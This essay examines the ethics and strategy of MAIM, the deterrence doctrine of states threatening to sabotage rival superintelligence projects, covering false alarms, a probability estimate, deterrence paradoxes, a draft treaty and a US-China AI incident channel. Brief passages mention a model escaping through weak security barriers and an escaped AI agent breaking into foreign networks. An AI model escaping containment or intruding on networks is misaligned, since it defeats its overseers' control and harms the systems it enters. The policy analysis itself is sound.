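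Abecassis also finds the argument circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival accept inspections, but without inspections a state doesn't know which project to threaten. It would have to threaten something it can see, such as ordinary data centres or property unrelated to AI, and its rival would have good reason to resist this as blackmail. Such a threat would also target people who have no part in the danger, so it would fail the test of discrimination.

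Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, thinks governments may watch chips and data centres, which they can count, and miss better algorithms, which may matter as much. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because it needed much less hardware than they expected. A government could also mistake harmless activity for a threat. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might conclude that it was racing towards superintelligence.

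Even a low rate of false alarms matters in a practice that lasts for years. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese analysts assess 12 of them once a month and wrongly raise the alarm in one assessment in 1,000. Over five years they would make 720 assessments. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.999⁷²⁰, or about 51%.

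Arnold shares Schelling's worry that each side would attack pre-emptively because it expected the other to. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr similarly warned in their RAND critique that states would attack prematurely because of bad intelligence, and that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that these dangers are real but blame the race to superintelligence, not MAIM. They argue that without any agreed structure, poorly informed states would probably attack early anyway, and a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war. This is their best argument, and it supports talking, inspecting and explaining the escalation ladder, all of which would help whether or not states accepted sabotage. It is a much weaker argument for accepting sabotage, because officials who regard sabotage as a normal part of the rivalry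 will find it easier to order.

### Would the threat change anyone's mind?

A state may not want to carry out its threat to sabotage a rival. Wildeford and Delaney note that China might steal an American model and so keep up without sabotaging anything. China might also not believe that American AI was about to dominate it, or might fear nuclear war more than domination. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that military hackers routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology. That makes preparation likely, but a president or party leader still has to order the attack.

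The threat of sabotage may also fail to make the target stop its project. The RAND critics observe that halting a project leaves a state about as badly off as having it sabotaged. If the state continues, it might succeed.

Let *V* be the value of superintelligence to the state and *p* the chance that sabotage stops the project. Let *C* be any loss from being sabotaged beyond the project itself, and *S* the value of whatever the state can keep if it complies. Carrying on is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *pC* on average, and complying is worth *S*. The RAND critics consider a case where *C* and *S* are both about zero, so carrying on is the better choice unless sabotage is certain to work.

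Suppose *V* is 100 and *p* is 80%. Carrying on is then worth 20. The saboteur could raise *C* to 30 by threatening other things the state values, which would make carrying on worth −4. Or it could raise *S* above 20, for example by leaving the state free to develop safer AI and offering it a share of the benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja's red line raises *S* somewhat, because a developer that avoids a recursion can keep its other work. Raising *S* is also morally better, since it hurts nobody. If leaders think *V* is almost unlimited, though, neither change may be enough.

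Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could make an attack hard to attribute by imitating another country's code and methods. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because a developer who expects sabotage has reason to hold back no matter who carries it out. But they also want states to use early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. Secret sabotage may be less likely than open sabotage to start a war, but it is much worse at conveying that warning. Engineers who blame themselves for a failed training run won't know they were warned, and a government that blames the wrong country may respond to the wrong threat.

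### Delaney's estimate

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, estimated how likely MAIM is to happen, assuming for simplicity that the United States leads in AI and China tries to stop it. He gave a probability for each of three steps:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence: 70%.
2. If so, China attacks American AI and delays it by at least six months: 60%.
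3. If both of those hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a third world war: 60%.

Multiplying the first two probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and multiplying that by the third gives about 0.25. Delaney therefore estimates a 25% chance that MAIM's dynamics will slow AI development by at least six months. The estimate doesn't cover whether MAIM would make the world safer or whether the regime would last.

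But his second step already includes a six-month delay, so by his own definitions the chance of such a delay is 42%, and 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down. In the remaining 17% (0.42 × 0.4), China delays American AI and the United States doesn't back down. Not all of those cases would end in war, but they carry the greatest risk of it. The steps also leave out the best result for MAIM's supporters, in which the threat alone deters the United States from racing and China never has to attack.

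The figures are one analyst's judgements. Lowering each by ten percentage points would give an answer of 15%, and raising each by ten points would give 39%.

Delaney separately considers whether MAIM would be desirable. He thinks the answer depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe with and without extra time, and how much better or worse a future shared with China would be than one dominated by the United States. Someone who thinks safety is nearly hopeless without a long pause may accept a good deal of risk to get one, while someone who expects a nuclear winter to follow a failed threat will not.

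### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

If a state threatens an attack that it would be wrong to carry out, and the threat works, nobody gets hurt. Philosophers have disagreed since the Cold War about whether such a threat is permissible.

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), Gregory Kavka imagined a government that can prevent an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate against mostly innocent people. Retaliating would be wrong, because once deterrence has failed, killing them would serve no good purpose. Although intending to do wrong usually seems wrong too, Kavka concluded that it can be right to form an intention that would be wrong to carry out, because the intention itself may prevent the attack.

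John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez rejected this kind of reasoning in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). They argued that a government that sincerely threatens to destroy cities has a conditional intention to murder, which is wrong whatever it prevents. Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* that the threat was immoral but that states could not yet safely give it up, so they had a duty to look for a way to stop relying on it.

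Threats to interrupt a dangerous training run mostly avoid this paradox. Unlike nuclear retaliation, carrying out the threat could still achieve its purpose, and it need not kill anyone. A state that would be justified in stopping the run would normally be justified in warning that it will. If the state has no just cause, the threat is wrong even if it works, just as a mugger does wrong even if he never uses his knife.

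The paradox arises again at a higher level of escalation, when a state threatens targets unrelated to AI. Abecassis uses the standard distinction between deterrence by denial, which is a threat to make the unwanted project fail, and deterrence by punishment, which is a threat to harm its owner in response. He doubts that denial would be enough. Developers can return to a copy of the model saved before the sabotage, and even Stuxnet left most of the centrifuges it could have hit undamaged. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both continued to make progress, but more slowly.

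If Abecassis is right, MAIM would work only if states threatened punishment, and such threats are the hardest to justify because the punishment would fall on people who are not responsible for the project. A state could bluff, and its leaders would then at least not intend to do wrong. But it would have to train people to carry out the attack and persuade its rival that they would, and in a crisis those people might actually do it.

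In 1983 America's Catholic bishops accepted nuclear deterrence only on strict conditions, as a step towards disarmament. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly describe MAIM as temporary. Accepting MAIM on that basis is reasonable if governments are really working towards a replacement, but nuclear deterrence was still in place more than 40 years after the bishops' letter.

### Keeping one's own systems open to attack

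The theologian Paul Ramsey compared nuclear deterrence to preventing road accidents by tying babies to the bumpers of cars. People would drive very carefully, but doing this to the babies would still be monstrous. Walzer replied that people living under nuclear deterrence, unlike the babies, can go about their ordinary lives.

MAIM leaves machines exposed rather than cities, which is a great improvement. But Walzer's reply is weaker if the machines are exposed because their security is poor. A missile can hit an undefended city only if someone launches it, but thieves can break into a badly protected network at any time, and a patient whose records are on it may suffer even if no state ever carries out a threat.

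Delaney lists policies that would suit someone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence, and one of them is to forgo the highest level of cybersecurity. Rivals could then see more of what a laboratory was doing and could disrupt it by hacking instead of bombing. This is a serious argument, because a frightened rival that cannot hack a data centre may be tempted to use missiles. But weaker security would also help terrorists steal a dangerous model, which Hendrycks and colleagues want to prevent. It might also help a model to escape, since some of the barriers against hackers also contain the model.

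Leaving a data centre above ground is different, because it doesn't make burglary any easier. A government could reasonably ask a developer to train its most powerful models in an ordinary building, on machines that serve nobody else, with staff who know the risk, because the developer runs the project by choice. Hospitals and banks haven't chosen to take part, and a government that kept their systems weak to reassure a rival would wrong the people who depend on them.

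Mazarr, like Frelinger and Mueller, would rather protect AI systems than keep them vulnerable. Their approach is better for customers but would be less reassuring to a rival that fears what is happening inside the protected buildings, so protection needs to come with some form of inspection.

### Sabotage under a treaty

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. A draft treaty published with the book would ban superintelligence. Article XII of the treaty would let a state take "Protective Actions" if it had credible evidence that someone was developing superintelligence in breach of the ban or was about to. The state could sabotage the work by hacking, seize chips, or destroy hardware by military force.

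The action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, the state must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may not use the action as a pretext for taking territory or changing a regime. It must also publicly state the action's purpose, its targets and when it will stop, although it may delay doing so for security reasons.

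Consent would make a large moral difference. A government that signed the treaty and then broke it would have little ground to complain about being sabotaged, because it had agreed to the rules. Training the banned model would be illegal, which it usually is not at present. The parties would also have promised not to treat measured sabotage as a provocation, which would reduce the risk of war between them.

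The government's consent doesn't cover a foreign clinic that rents servers in the same building, or even a domestic one. Article XII requires parties to minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". That is too weak for a treaty that would authorise military strikes in peacetime.

The draft also doesn't require a joint decision. A single state may assess the evidence and act on it, and the treaty's Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. A finding that the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed can lead to measures against that state. The prospect of a review should make officials more careful, but the review can't undo the damage. Buchanan and Keohane wanted states to present their evidence before using preventive force as well as afterwards. The treaty could at least require a second government to agree before a state acts, except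 in an emergency. This would offer some protection against the unilateralist's curse.

The most contested provision allows action against states that have not signed the treaty, although a treaty normally binds only its parties. Article XII cites the right of self-defence and declares that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every party, but states cannot give away a non-party's rights by agreeing with each other. The danger itself could justify stopping a non-party, but the agreement doesn't add to that danger, just as an agreement among neighbours wouldn't make the fire more dangerous in the case of the man burning rubbish beside a dry forest.

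The treaty would still somewhat strengthen the case for sabotaging a non-party. Its parties would have given up the work they wanted to stop elsewhere, so they would not be hypocrites, and more governments might have examined the evidence. But the non-party may have had a decent reason to refuse, such as honest doubt that superintelligence is near or terms that favoured the countries already ahead. It also has not promised to refrain from retaliating.

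Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage could lead states towards this kind of cooperation, since wary rivals would not accept a halt unless someone could detect and stop violations. That is a good reason to include enforcement in an agreement, but a weaker reason to obtain the agreement by threats. Signing to save one's data centres from attack shows very little consent, and a treaty is void under international law if one side obtained it by an unlawful threat of force.

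### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China are far from such a treaty, but they have begun to talk about AI. Their negotiators discussed it during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). On 25 September, after President Trump met President Xi in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, along with a communication channel for "SI incidents".

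China's State Council confirmed both the next day but called them an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", according to the two texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term. The leaders' remarks also differed in substance. Before the summit, Trump said that he and China both wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

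The leaders were due to take the idea further at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Before leaving for China, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share methods of testing advanced models and set up a direct way to report serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, says an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

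Much depends on what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could trigger a notification. Both governments would first need to require their companies to report such events. Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would include deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

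The September announcements of the channel don't commit either government to leave the other's AI alone. But the channel could reduce the danger of false alarms. China could ask about a suspicious American project before acting against it, and the United States could quickly admit that an escaped AI agent, not its military, had broken into a Chinese network.

A hotline between the United States and China will be useful only if each side believes what the other tells it, and secret sabotage would make that much harder. If American officials spoiled a Chinese training run and denied it over the hotline, China would have less reason to believe them the next time they said an attack was an accident, even if they were telling the truth.
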